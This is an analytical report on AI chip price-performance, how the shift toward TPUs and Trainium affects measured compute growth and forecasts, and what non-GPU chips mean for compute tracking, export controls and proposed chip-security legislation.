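How much progress counts as a mix effect depends on what counts as a type. If every chip model is its own type, nearly all progress is a mix effect, because a given model's speed never changes and its price changes slowly. It is more useful here to treat each family, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, as one type that improves with each generation.

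Epoch AI now publishes an aggregate measure of price-performance that covers 24 chips, including TPUs, Trainium2 and Ascend. By this measure, price-performance has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36–66%. It grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

The 49% annual growth rate is for total processing performance per dollar, which differs slightly from H100e per dollar. Epoch AI rates each chip by its best number format, so the GB300 scores 50% higher than the GB200 because of its 4-bit arithmetic, though both count as 2.5 H100e. Rating the GB300 by its 8-bit speed lowers the growth rate to about 40% a year.

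Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures also show how much the cheaper chips have contributed. These costs per H100e use 8-bit rates and late-2025 dollars:

| Year | All chips | Nvidia GPUs | All chips compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $29,500 | $32,400 | 9% lower |
| 2024 | $24,000 | $29,200 | 18% lower |
| 2025 | $14,300 | $17,200 | 17% lower |

The Nvidia column leaves out the A800 and H800, two Nvidia chips made for China that Epoch AI groups with other designers' chips. Part of the widening after 2023 comes from better coverage of AMD, Amazon and Huawei.

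The gap hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, when coverage was the same. Chips from designers other than Nvidia rose from 19% to 21% of spending, and this shift accounts for about 3% of the year's improvement in price-performance. About two-thirds came from better Nvidia GPUs, and the rest came from better chips from the other designers, mainly Google's move to the v6e. So far, cheaper chips have raised average price-performance without adding much to its growth rate. A fit to the data since 2023 gives growth of about 40% a year for all chips and 36% for Nvidia's alone.

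### A worked example

A larger shift would matter more. Dividing estimated prices by H100e ratings gives the cost of compute on each chip.

| Chip | Estimated price | H100e | Cost per H100e | Whose price it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2025) | $26,000 | 1.0 | $26,000 | Nvidia's customers |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | $37,200 | 2.53 | $14,700 | Nvidia's customers |
| Nvidia GB300, per GPU | $43,200 | 2.53 | $17,100 | Nvidia's customers |
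| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.54 | $10,800 | AMD's customers |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 | Google, paying Broadcom |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,150 | Google, paying Broadcom |
| Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 | Amazon's unit cost |
| Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.8 | $25,000 | Huawei's customers |

Suppose that buyers spend 90% of their money on GB200s and 10% on TPU v7s. A million dollars buys 68 H100e on GB200s or 194 on TPUs, so the average is:

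0.9 × 68 + 0.1 × 194 ≈ 81 H100e per million dollars

If TPUs rise to 30% of spending, the average becomes:

0.7 × 68 + 0.3 × 194 ≈ 106 H100e per million dollars

The average dollar buys 31% more compute, though neither the chips nor their prices have changed. With Trainium2 instead of the TPU, the gain is 25%.

The 31% depends heavily on the TPU's price. It would be 40% at $9,800 and 23% at $14,700, the two ends of Epoch AI's price range for the v7. Older estimates have shifted by similar amounts. The January 2026 revision of Epoch AI's TPU model cut the implied cost per H100e by about a quarter without any news about prices.

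Whether a non-GPU chip raises average performance per dollar depends on which GPU it replaces. Ascend 910Cs cost more per H100e than GB200s, so moving a tenth of spending from GB200s to 910Cs would lower the average by 4%. Chinese buyers can't legally choose the GB200, though. The H20, the GPU that Nvidia designed for them, cost about $80,000 per H100e, more than the 910C, so replacing H20s with 910Cs raises the average.

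### Much of the gap is margin

In the example, Nvidia's price includes Nvidia's profit, while Google's includes only Broadcom's and Amazon's is close to the cost of having the chip made. Epoch AI acknowledges that these differences make TPUs and Trainium look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer.

Per H100e, the TPU v7 is 65% cheaper on price but only 23% cheaper on production cost. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the standalone version of the GPU in a GB200, costs about $6,400 to make, or $2,800 per H100e, and that a TPU v7 costs about $5,050, or $2,200 per H100e.

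If Nvidia and Broadcom both earned a 60% gross margin, the B200 would cost $7,000 per H100e and the TPU v7 $5,400. Tripling the TPU share of spending would then raise average price-performance by 6% instead of 31%. This comparison slightly overstates the role of margin, because the GB200 price includes part of an accompanying processor and some server hardware.

A company that avoids Nvidia's markup gets more compute for its money, and a count of how much compute the world buys should include that extra compute. But the saving is not technical progress, because a change in Nvidia's or Google's prices could erase it without any change in the chips.

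### Cost of ownership narrows the gap

Chips need servers, networks, buildings and electricity, and these cost nearly as much for a TPU as for a GPU. Total cost of ownership (TCO) adds these costs to the chip's price and divides the total by the chip's hours of use. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimate that an hour of TPU v7 costs Google about 44% less than an hour of GB200.

The TPU v7 has 8% less peak compute than the GPU, but each dollar of hourly cost still buys about 65% more H100e on it. With spending measured as total cost of ownership (TCO), raising TPUs from 10% to 30% of spending improves average compute per dollar by 12%. The gain would be 15% if the two chips had the same peak compute.

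Outside customers pay more for TPUs than Google does. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic rents TPU v7s from Google for $1.60 an hour, up to 30% less than the cost of a GB200. If the discount is the full 30%, a GB200 costs about $2.29 an hour and a v7 costs Google about $1.28, so Google charges Anthropic 25% more than its own cost. For a customer like Anthropic, tripling the TPU share improves average price-performance by only 6%. The price gap between the two chips would be wider for a customer who also had to rent the GB200s, because the cloud provider would add a margin.

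Prices for complete racks lead to a similar result. Patel and colleagues report that, in the same agreement, Broadcom sells Anthropic 400,000 TPU v7s in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. SemiAnalysis, the research firm they write for, puts a GB200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 for each of its 72 GPUs. The TPU racks cost $10,700 per H100e and the Nvidia racks about $18,400. HSBC's lower estimate of $2.6 million for the Nvidia rack would reduce the Nvidia figure to about $14,300 and halve the gain from a larger TPU share.

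| How the cost is counted | Blackwell, per H100e | TPU v7, per H100e | Gain when TPUs rise from 10% to 30% of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chip prices | $14,700 | $5,150 | 31% |
| Chips, both at a 60% margin | $7,000 | $5,400 | 6% |
| Complete racks | $18,400 | $10,700 | 13% |
| TCO, TPU owned by Google | $0.90 an hour | $0.55 an hour | 12% |
| TCO, TPU rented from Google | $0.90 an hour | $0.69 an hour | 6% |

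For most purposes, 6–13% is a better guide than 31%. The higher figure applies only to chips that Google buys for itself, and only when chips alone are counted.

These estimates are a year old, and Google may charge more in newer contracts. Patel and colleagues already thought Anthropic's price was at the low end of what Google offered. List prices are no guide to contract prices, since Google lists the v6e at $2.70 an hour, or $2.90 per H100e, four times what Anthropic reportedly pays on the v7. No comparable contract price for Trainium seems to be public.

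In September 2026, Google Cloud's Thomas Kurian said that Google's own chips pay for themselves in half the time that GPUs take (Haranas 2026, *Google Cloud CEO*). Payback time is the cost of a system divided by the cash it brings in each year. If a TPU system costs Google half as much per H100e as a GPU system and pays back twice as fast, it brings in the same cash per H100e, so Google keeps the whole saving. If it costs less than half as much, with the same payback time, customers get some of the saving. Kurian's remark is weak evidence that Google keeps a good part of the cost saving, because he was speaking at an investor conference and may have counted income from Google's AI services as well as rent.

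### Useful work per dollar

All these figures use peak compute. The cost of useful work also depends on utilisation:

cost of useful work = hourly cost ÷ (peak compute × utilisation)

Patel and colleagues assume that a GB300 reaches 30% utilisation in training. A TPU v7 rented at Anthropic's price then breaks even with it at 19%. At 40%, which they believe Anthropic can reach, useful training compute costs 52% less on the TPU. If both chips reached 30%, the saving would be 36%. The other 16 percentage points therefore depend on the assumption that Anthropic's engineers get higher utilisation from TPUs than is usual on GPUs. This is plausible, since several of them used to work on Google's compilers, but few other customers could match it.

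Some independent measurements are now available for inference. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reports up to 50% better performance per dollar on the TPU v7 than on Nvidia's B200 and B300. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) explains that the test used one open model, Qwen 3.5, with 8-bit numbers and single-turn requests. With a 50% advantage, the gain from tripling the TPU share would be about 10%, in line with the TCO estimates. But 50% is the best case, and the 8-bit test did not use the Nvidia chips' faster 4-bit arithmetic. Google's customers have been asking for results on long, multi-turn agent tasks, which might be quite different.

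*TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026) quotes Kurian's larger claims that TPUs offer 2.7 times the price-performance in training and 80% more in inference, but gives no baseline. The claims are relevant to the mix effect if he was comparing TPUs with GPUs, but he may have been comparing new TPUs with old ones, which would make them a measure of improvement within a type.

The choice of performance measure can affect price-performance trends as much as the mix of chips does. According to Epoch AI, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent therefore provided about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier. A price-performance trend based on inference would have risen much faster than one based on peak 8-bit compute.

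### The effect cannot last

A share of spending can't exceed 100%, so the mix effect can raise price-performance but can't keep it growing indefinitely. Its contribution also shrinks as the non-GPU share rises. In the example with chip prices, moving TPUs from 10% to 20% of spending raises average price-performance by 16%, the next ten points raise it by 14%, and the last ten by 7%.

The full gain of 31% equals 8 months of progress if price-performance otherwise grows 49% a year, or 11 months if it grows 35%. The 6% gain for a renter equals two or three months.

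Extrapolating from a period when the chip mix is changing rapidly can produce large errors. Suppose every chip family's price-performance improves by 35% a year while TPUs go from 10% to 30% of spending over two years. An analyst would measure growth of 55% a year. Projecting that rate over the next five years implies that a dollar will buy 8.9 times as much compute. If the mix then stops changing, the true figure will be 4.5 times.

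Nvidia could also narrow the gap by cutting prices. At a 60% margin, it could sell a B200 for $16,000, less than half the current price of a GPU in a GB200 system. A 30% price cut would raise the average in the worked example by 33% with no change in the TPU share, slightly more than the gain from tripling that share. TPUs may therefore affect price-performance as much by pressuring Nvidia to cut prices as by gaining share.

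Some evidence suggests that competition from non-GPU accelerators has already lowered the effective price of GPUs, though not their list prices. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia prefers investing in its largest customers to cutting prices, because a visible cut would reduce its margins and alarm shareholders. They calculate that such investment saved OpenAI about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it had deployed any TPUs. Nvidia gets shares in return, so the investment isn't quite a discount, but to the extent that it works like one, GPU prices in the usual series are too high and measured price-performance is too low.

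Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, could close the gap. A Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100e, so at $45,500, slightly more than Epoch AI's central price for the GB300, it would cost $5,150 per H100e, the same as a TPU v7. But Nvidia may well charge more for Rubin, and the two match only at 8 bits. At 16 bits, a $45,500 Rubin would still cost about twice as much as a v7 for the same compute. Epoch AI's sales data doesn't include Rubin yet, and Google will have moved on to its eighth generation by the time Rubin is common.

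Google's outside sales will reduce the measured price-performance of TPUs once Epoch AI averages the price over all buyers. If half of all v7s went to outside customers at $15,000, 25% more than Google pays, the average price would rise to $13,500, and a dollar would appear to buy 11% less TPU compute even though the chips were no worse than before.

### Turning spending into compute

Forecasters often know more about future spending than about future chips, so they estimate compute by dividing spending by an assumed price. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses a total cost of ownership per H100e that falls from $50,000 to $15,000 in four years. This is a 1.35-fold improvement per year, the same rate that the forecast takes from Epoch AI's historical trend for chip efficiency. At $15,000 per H100e, a trillion dollars of spending corresponds to 67 million H100e.

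Estimating compute by applying GPU prices to all chip spending gives too low a figure. At the GB200's $14,700 per H100e, the $12.5 billion that Google spent on TPUs in 2025 would have bought 0.85 million H100e, but Google got about 2.3 million. The error is smaller for the whole market because most spending goes to Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's figures, chip spending in 2025 was $196 billion and bought about 13.7 million H100e. At Nvidia's average price, it would have bought 11.4 million, or 17% less.

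The opposite mistake can be worse. Capital spending covers far more than chips, so a forecaster who uses the TPU's chip price for it will get too much compute. Suppose that a company spends $100 billion on complete racks, 30% of it on TPUs:

- With Nvidia rack prices for everything, the estimate is 5.4 million H100e.
- With the right rack price for each type, it is 6.6 million.
- With Nvidia rack prices for the GPUs and chip prices for the TPUs, it is 9.6 million.

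A forecaster has to use a price that covers the same things as the spending. Using the wrong kind of price for TPUs makes the estimate 46% too high, a larger error than ignoring them, which makes it 18% too low. A TPU v7 costs $12,000 as a chip and $25,000 in a finished rack. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's rental of 600,000 TPUs is worth $42 billion, or $70,000 each, which pays for five years at $1.60 an hour, including electricity and space.

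Direct sales of TPUs will make the choice between rack prices and chip prices more important. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Google will sell $84 billion of TPUs directly to customers in 2027, according to 정. That would buy 7.8 million H100e at v7 rack prices, or 16 million at v7 chip prices. The lower figure is probably closer because Google sells whole systems, though newer TPUs may offer more compute per dollar.

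Contract terms can affect the price of compute more than the type of chip does. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At the $0.69 per H100e-hour that Anthropic reportedly pays for long-term TPU rental, this would cover about 6.6 million H100e, which is a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and certainly too high. At the roughly $3,300 a month per H100e that Google agreed to pay SpaceX for GPUs, it would cover only 1.0 million. The SpaceX rate is roughly $4.50 an hour, five times the estimated cost of owning a GB200. Scarcity and short notice presumably explain most of the difference, and a forecast based on either price alone would be far off.

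Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. At that scale, a 10% error in the assumed price changes the compute estimate by several million H100e. A careful forecast would separate spending on racks from spending on buildings and power, and give each chip family its own price and rate of improvement. It would also state the TPU and Trainium shares of spending it assumes and cap them, so that it doesn't treat a temporary shift in the mix as a permanent growth rate.

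## What a growing non-GPU share does to compute tracking

Attempts to track AI compute have mostly focused on Nvidia's GPUs, which Nvidia sells openly and covers in its quarterly investor reports. More than a quarter of the world's AI compute is now on other chips, so methods built around GPUs produce inaccurate estimates. The errors are largest for Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies trackers most want to follow.

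### Who tracks compute, and why

Compute is one of the few inputs to AI progress that outsiders can estimate. Forecasters use it to predict how capable models will become and which developers will lead. Epoch AI publishes its data on chip ownership mainly for researchers, policymakers and the public, because it thinks the distribution of compute will affect AI progress and society.

Governments track compute to apply laws. Export controls limit which countries can get chips above a certain performance level. Other laws depend on how much compute a developer used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

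Governments can also require companies to report their computing clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required this for clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 of Google's Ironwood TPUs at 8-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

These thresholds all count operations, so in principle they apply equally to every type of chip. But outsiders who want to check a company's figures usually have to estimate operations from revenue, purchases, chip-hours or power, using conversion rates based on GPUs.

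### Four shortcuts and their errors

| Shortcut | Example | Shortcut's answer | Fuller estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Nvidia's sales as all compute | World stock, end of 2025 | 13.3 million H100e | 20.0 million H100e | 34% too low |
| Count a developer's GPUs | Anthropic, end of 2025 | 0.32 million H100e | 1.19 million H100e | 73% too low |
| Treat all chip-hours as H100-hours | 8 million hours on TPU v5p | 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations | 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 115% too high |
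| Assume GB200 efficiency | 1 GW of Trainium2 equipment | 1.21 million H100e | 0.75 million H100e | 60% too high |

In the Anthropic row, we assume that GPUs make up half of the company's compute outside Trainium. In the training row, we assume that both chips reach 40% of their peak 16-bit rate.

An analyst could correct the first error by dividing Nvidia's compute by its market share, but the result is only as accurate as the assumed share. If Nvidia's share has fallen from 66.5% to 60% and the analyst still uses the old figure, the estimated world total will be 10% too low. If Rubin has raised the share to 70%, the estimate will be 5% too high. An outdated share also distorts growth rates. With a fall to 60%, 2.6-fold growth in world compute would look like 2.35-fold.

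Counting only GPUs also distorts comparisons between developers. OpenAI would appear to have more than five times as much compute as Anthropic, but by the central estimates it has about 1.5 times as much. If 90% of DeepMind's compute is on TPUs, a GPU count would show DeepMind with a quarter of SpaceXAI's compute instead of two and a half times as much.

Capital spending has a similar problem. Epoch AI finds it a useful check on GPU purchases at Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia, but harder to interpret at Google and Amazon. Google's capital spending in 2025 was about $90 billion and Meta's was $72 billion. Meta accounted for roughly 13% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. If Google had spent the same fraction of its budget on Nvidia hardware, it would have accounted for 16%, but Epoch AI's estimate is 9%. Applying Meta's ratio to Google therefore overstates Google's GPU purchases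 by about 80%, yet understates its compute because it leaves out the TPUs.

An estimate based on chip-hours can be too high or too low, depending on the chip. Eight million hours on the v5p provide about half the compute of the EU's threshold, while the same number on Ironwood provide 2.7 times the threshold. A report of "8 million accelerator-hours" is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is above the threshold. If a developer trains a model on both GPUs and other chips, and outsiders count only the GPU-hours, their estimate will always be too low.

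Power is the most reliable of the four measures for a whole company. Converting Anthropic's estimated 1,377 megawatts at the rate that fits OpenAI's GPUs gives 1.23 million H100e, only 3% above the estimate that treats Trainium separately. Power is much less reliable for a single site, where one type of chip may use nearly all of it. Newer chips could make the conversion harder, since Google hasn't published a power rating for its TPUs.

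### Are custom chips easier to oversee?

One argument for why non-GPU chips are easier to track than GPUs is that so few companies have them. Outside China, Google and Amazon owned almost all the non-GPU compute at the end of 2025. They kept the chips mainly in data centres they controlled, and there was almost no resale market. An overseer could therefore get most of the information it needed from those two companies.

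Nvidia's GPUs are much more widely spread. According to Epoch AI, the five largest hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other owners include dozens of smaller AI cloud companies (neoclouds), government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and scientific laboratories. Smugglers can buy GPUs through distributors, but nobody could buy a TPU until 2026. A stolen TPU would also be hard to use without Google's software and networking.

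The opposing argument is that custom chips are harder to oversee because their owners don't disclose the numbers and there is no ordinary sale to record. The owner may also be the developer. When OpenAI rents Nvidia GPUs from Oracle, all three companies have records that an investigator can compare. But Google designs TPUs, runs them and trains Gemini on them. If Google understated its compute, no customer's accounts would contradict it.

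Sales of custom chips do leave some records. Broadcom sells TPUs to Google, and TSMC knows how many wafers it has processed. The public can't see those records in enough detail to track the chips, but a government with the power to demand them could. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from who is doing the tracking. Custom chips are harder to track for researchers who depend on public evidence, and probably easier for a regulator with legal powers.

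Trainium2 illustrates both sides: Epoch AI's estimate was far too high until Amazon corrected it with a single sentence in its results.

A company's chip count doesn't show what it uses the chips for. A cloud provider can confirm how large a cluster a customer rented and for how long. But Google owns DeepMind and supplies its chips, so a regulator would have to rely on Google for both the number of chips and how they are used. This is the best reason to think custom chips remain harder to oversee, even for governments.

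### What outside TPU sales change

Google's sales of TPUs to other companies weaken the case that the chips are easy to oversee. As customers and Oracle start to run TPUs in their own data centres, information about where the chips are and who uses them will be spread across more companies, and none will have all of it. A resale market could also develop, because some of these systems are bought with borrowed money, and lenders would want to find another user for the chips if a borrower defaulted.

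The same sales also weaken the opposing case because they create records. Google now discusses TPU sales with investors, and Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing disclosed its commitments to each major supplier. Neither source contains a chip count, but outsiders had much less information when Google kept every TPU.

Trackers will have to change how they assign chips to companies. Epoch AI credits every TPU to Google but plans to revisit this as Broadcom sells to outside customers. The 400,000 Ironwoods in Broadcom's reported deal with Anthropic equal about 930,000 H100e. Crediting them to Google would leave the world total unchanged but overstate Google's fleet and understate Anthropic's. Epoch AI also assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so an Ironwood that Anthropic rents counts as Google's, while one it buys should count as Anthropic's, even if both do the same work.

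So far the named outside buyers are few and large, so asking them directly would still be practical. Trainium should remain easier to track until at least late 2027, when Amazon plans to ship its first systems to outside data centres. If TPUs and Trainiums later spread to dozens of neoclouds, they will be about as hard to track as GPUs.

### Export rules cover TPUs and Trainium

US export controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), apply to chips based on performance, whatever their type. The main entry in the control list, 3A090, appears in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and a note to it explicitly includes TPUs and application-specific integrated circuits.

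Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A data centre chip falls in the top category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP per square millimetre of silicon) is at least 5.92.

| Chip | Calculation | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,800 |
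| TPU v5p | 918 × 8 | 7,300 |
| TPU v6e | 1,836 × 8 | 14,700 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 4,614 × 8 | 36,900 |
| Trainium2 | 667 × 16 | 10,700 |
| Trainium3 | 2,517 × 8 | 20,100 |

All of these are well above 4,800. Google's smaller v5e has a TPP of only about 3,200, but its export to China is still restricted. It falls in the top category if its silicon covers less than about 540 square millimetres, and otherwise in a lower one. To avoid both, it would need about 2,000 square millimetres of silicon, more than twice the largest single piece that chipmakers normally produce.

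The 2025 text requires a licence to send top-category chips to any country, with exceptions, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule that had extended the requirement worldwide. Exports to China had needed licences before that rule. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late 2026 Washington was still deciding on H200 exports to China case by case.

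Export controls apply even without a sale, so if Google ships its own TPUs to its own building in another country, that is still an export or re-export. But a TPU that goes into a data centre in Iowa and stays there never needs an export licence.

This also limits what the government learns from licence applications. The regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, require applicants to state the combined TPP of each item. For 10,000 Ironwoods, the figure would be 369 million. Combined TPP is a good measure for tracking because it works for any accelerator, but the Commerce Department receives it only for shipments that need a licence.

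The 2025 rule also applies to manufacturers. When a chip factory or packaging company exports advanced logic silicon, BIS presumes that it is a top-category data centre chip. An approved designer's datasheet or a low enough transistor count can rebut this presumption. Designers with only provisional status must also give information to the factory, which reports it to BIS. These records could help a government count chips that are never sold to an outside buyer, though that isn't their purpose, and the rule doesn't require established designers to publish their volumes.

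### Renting a chip is mostly not an export

For TPUs and Trainium, the rules on cloud access matter more than the rules on shipping, because most outside users rent. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that US controls generally don't stop a data centre from renting chips to customers in countries that need a licence to import them. A Chinese company that can't import Ironwood TPUs may therefore be able to rent them in Southeast Asia. Exceptions include cases where remote access transfers controlled technology or an American helps with certain restricted activities.

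The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to regulate such access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill's stated purpose in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) is to control remote access to "items", a term that covers TPUs as well as GPUs. BIS would have to decide which chips, customers and countries to cover before the bill restricted anything.

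The Senate had not voted on its own version by the end of July. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The definition could matter a great deal for non-GPU chips, because a rule that covers only the rental of whole machines might miss services like Amazon's Bedrock, which sells the output of models that run mostly on Trainium.

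### Chips that stay in the United States

Congress may soon add requirements on chip location. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that three chip bills were likely to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding them to the final package, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which cites Politico. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that the package also includes language on remote access. None of the three bills had become law by the start of December.

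Two House amendments from June show what the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act might require, though the final text may differ. On chip security, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposes that every covered chip abroad have a mechanism for checking that nobody has illegally diverted it. The amendment uses the same control-list entries as the export rules, so it covers TPUs and Trainium. The Commerce Department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

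Such a record would be the closest thing yet to an official register of accelerators, but it would leave out most of them. The amendment explicitly excludes chips in the United States, which Epoch AI estimates from customs records has about 72% of the world's AI compute. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bills, described the aim as tagging "any chip that leaves the United States".

Even abroad, a hyperscaler's own chips would face lighter checks. Huizenga's text lets an American company comply by periodically stating that all its chips are accounted for, provided that it keeps secure control of them. Google could presumably use this option for TPUs in its European data centres. A foreign company that bought TPUs might need on-site audits or software that checks a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server.

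The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks built into chips could give attackers a new way in. The objection is stronger for chips that change hands than for those that Google or Amazon keep, because company statements require no new software on the chip. Huizenga's text also rules out mandatory kill switches and physical changes to hardware for location checks.

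In a separate amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Mast (2026) proposed banning exports of chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more to China and other countries of concern. Ironwood is well above that limit. Trainium3 is just below it but could still be banned under a second test, on performance density. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban would start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower if their performance density is high enough. Older chips between the two limits would need a licence. A chip could also need a licence because of its memory bandwidth, but that test counts only DRAM, the type of memory that GPUs and TPUs rely on. Chips that keep a model's weights in SRAM, such as Groq's, would be restricted only if they met one of the other tests.

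Mast's amendment could indirectly reveal something about chips that never leave the country. It would let "trusted" American companies send chips to most countries without a licence if they keep at least half of their total processing performance in the United States. To show that it meets this condition, Google or Amazon would have to add up the processing performance of its whole fleet, including custom chips in the United States. The amendment calls for annual audits or statements of compliance. Officials could presumably see the total in an audit, but they might not see it if a company submitted only a statement.

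The amendment would also require the government to compare national stocks of compute. Before approving a licence for China, officials would have to certify that it would not harm the American lead in "total nationally-installed processing power capacity". To do that properly, they would need to count TPUs, Trainiums and Ascends.

Private tracking has so far centered on Nvidia. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November that neoclouds outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. A neocloud that also had TPUs would need a separate system to track them.

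### China's domestic chips and import data

Import data no longer gives a fair picture of China's AI compute, as it did when nearly all of the country's best chips came from abroad. Nvidia officially delivered about 80,000 H100e to China in 2025, while Huawei and Cambricon together delivered about 560,000. Official imports of finished chips therefore made up only about an eighth of the new compute.

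Changes in imports can be just as misleading. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and tells investors to expect no revenue there, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the latest quarter. The drop in sales could mean that Chinese companies have less compute than they want, or that they are using more Ascends. If Huawei doubled its 2025 deliveries while Nvidia's fell to zero, the compute added in a year would still rise by about 70%.

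Data on component imports is of limited use for estimating how many Ascend chips are made. The TSMC silicon and foreign memory in many recent Ascends may have entered China long before the chips were finished. As Chinese suppliers replace these components, trade data will increasingly show only imports of chipmaking machines. Those machines can also make phone processors, and their number is a poor guide to how many working Ascends are produced.

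Official import figures also miss smuggled GPUs, which customs records don't identify as such, and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI now estimates the smuggled GPUs separately and doesn't count the rented compute as China's. An estimate of the compute Chinese developers can use has to combine legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic output and foreign rental, and the last two are becoming harder to see in trade statistics.

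American officials also struggle to estimate China's domestic chip output, as the Commerce Department's low count of Ascend chips for 2025 suggests. Mast's amendment would require a new assessment of Chinese production for 2026 and 2027. That assessment would be much more useful if it separated designs by performance and specified whether it counts chips with foreign parts.

### Disclosures that would help most

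Complete datasheets would be the easiest improvement to compute tracking. Google could publish the power draw of each TPU and clarify the 8-bit speed of the 8i. Customers who rent or buy the chips can measure much of this anyway, so Google would lose very little by publishing it.

A yearly count of TPUs by generation would improve estimates of the world total the most. If Google confirmed its exact stock, the 90% interval for the non-GPU share at the end of 2025 would narrow from 24–31% to about 25–30%. An equally exact count from Nvidia would narrow it further, to roughly 26–29%.

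Publishing a total chip count would harm Google's business more than publishing a datasheet would. Anyone could divide Google's payments to Broadcom by the number of chips to get a good estimate of the price per chip, which would help customers negotiate lower rents. Rivals would also learn how quickly Google is adding capacity. Waiting six months or a year to publish would remove much of the information's commercial value but leave it useful for tracking. Amazon has already published a total for Trainium2 with no obvious harm to its business, though it did so when it wanted to advertise strong demand.

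Broadcom could make compute easier to track by reporting revenue from complete racks separately from revenue from chips. This would reveal something about Broadcom's margins, but not how many chips each customer buys. Reporting unit sales for each customer would be more informative but much more sensitive, because it would expose the plans of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to one another.

The most valuable disclosure from frontier developers would be their compute by chip family, divided between training, research and serving customers. DeepMind's total is uncertain by a factor of 2.5, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how its remaining compute divides between TPUs and GPUs. Companies have good reason to keep these figures private, since they show how much a developer is investing in its next model. Giving them to a regulator or auditor in confidence would mostly address that concern,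 but researchers would still have to guess unless the regulator published industry totals.

Huawei is the least likely to disclose voluntarily, and it doesn't even report its Ascend revenue. An exact chip count could help American officials work out which suppliers to restrict next, so disclosure would probably hurt Huawei more than any of the American companies.
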